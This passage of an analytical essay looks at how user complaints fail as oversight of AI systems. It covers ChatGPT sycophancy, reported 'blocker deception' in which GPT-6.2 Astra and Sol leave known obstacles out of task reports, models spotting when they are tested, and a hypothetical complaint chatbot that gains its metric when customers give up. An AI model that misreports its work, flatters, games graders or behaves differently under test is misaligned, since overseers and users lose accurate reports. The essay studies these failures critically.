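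Users who noticed the sycophancy often dealt with it privately. They told ChatGPT to challenge them, asked more neutral questions, skipped the compliments or switched to a competitor. About 8 per cent of the discussion was about custom instructions for reducing sycophancy.

These remedies may help the user but make the ratings less reliable as evidence. Suppose 100 people rate an assistant that flatters its users, and only the 50 who enjoy flattery approve. If 20 of the 50 who dislike it leave for a competitor, approval rises from 50 per cent to 62.5 per cent, even though the assistant has not changed.

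Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10 per cent of the forum discussion was positive about sycophancy and related behaviour, and slightly less was negative. Some people credited ChatGPT's warmth with helping them through trauma, isolation or a mental health crisis. The estimates are rough because they come from counting words associated with emotions, and forum posts can't show how many people never noticed any flattery. Users' memories can also be unreliable. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and later versions as flattering, even though OpenAI withdrew a flattering version that April.

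The forum provides no independent evidence on causes. Some users blamed training on human feedback, and many thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose to keep people using it. They were guessing, since they had no access to the training.

### Obstacles that models leave out of their reports

A user can at least read a flattering answer and question it. When a model carries out a long task alone, the user may see only its final report. If a file the model needed was missing and the model doesn't mention this, the report may still look fine.

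OpenAI found more omissions of this kind in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, two models it released in November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) relays the company's summary that both did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the problem, which it calls "blocker deception".

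According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the omissions became more common in two tests, while the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. The two changes may be unrelated, but together they look like displacement, since an improper action is easier to spot than a missing sentence. Both results come from tests, not from the models' work for customers.

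Nobody has shown that training on feedback caused the omissions. Mowshowitz's later post, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), describes Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wants something else. Højmark and colleagues' results with o3 make this plausible, but they tested a different model, and Mowshowitz is giving an opinion. The omissions could also come from pressure to be brief. OpenAI advertises that both models use fewer words and symbols to complete a task, which may lead them to drop the awkward parts of a report along with the padding.

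Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models can therefore report many of these obstacles when told to, so the omissions aren't simply failures to detect them. Like the emergency instructions OpenAI gave GPT-4o that Sunday night, this fix is quick because it needs no retraining. But it doesn't change the models' underlying tendency to omit obstacles, and people who use the models outside Codex may not benefit unless their own software supplies similar instructions.

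The tests may also understate the problem, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. The American air monitors that Zou studied had a similar weakness, since polluters knew the sampling dates in advance. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave better in it, but a developer would learn more from checking reports on real tasks against the record of what the model did than from these tests.

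Complaints are a poor substitute for checking a model's work. Mowshowitz thinks most user feedback on Astra was negative, and links this to its poor grasp of what people want. Users can see that a model has done the wrong task, but to discover that it didn't mention an obstacle, they would have to go through the work themselves, which they were hoping to avoid.

### When an AI system answers the complaints

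An AI system can also keep complaints from reaching the people who would act on them. Suppose a company has a chatbot answer complaints first, and judges it by how few customers go on to reach staff. Out of 1,000 customers who complain, 400 have their problem solved by the chatbot, 300 reach a person who helps them, and 300 give up. By the company's measure, the chatbot has dealt with 70 per cent of complaints, because the measure counts the customers who gave up along with those the chatbot helped.

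The company now makes the option of speaking to a person harder to find. The chatbot still solves 400 problems, but only 150 customers get through to staff and 450 give up. The measure improves to 85 per cent, while the number of people helped falls from 700 to 550. If the company surveys only customers whose problems the chatbot solved, its satisfaction figures won't fall either.

These numbers are invented, and the example is a prediction from the theory of complaint-based oversight, not a finding about any company. If a developer also trained the chatbot on this measure, the training would favour any reply that ended the conversation, whether it solved the problem or made the customer give up. The company could find out which by asking a random sample of the customers who never reached a person whether they still had the problem.
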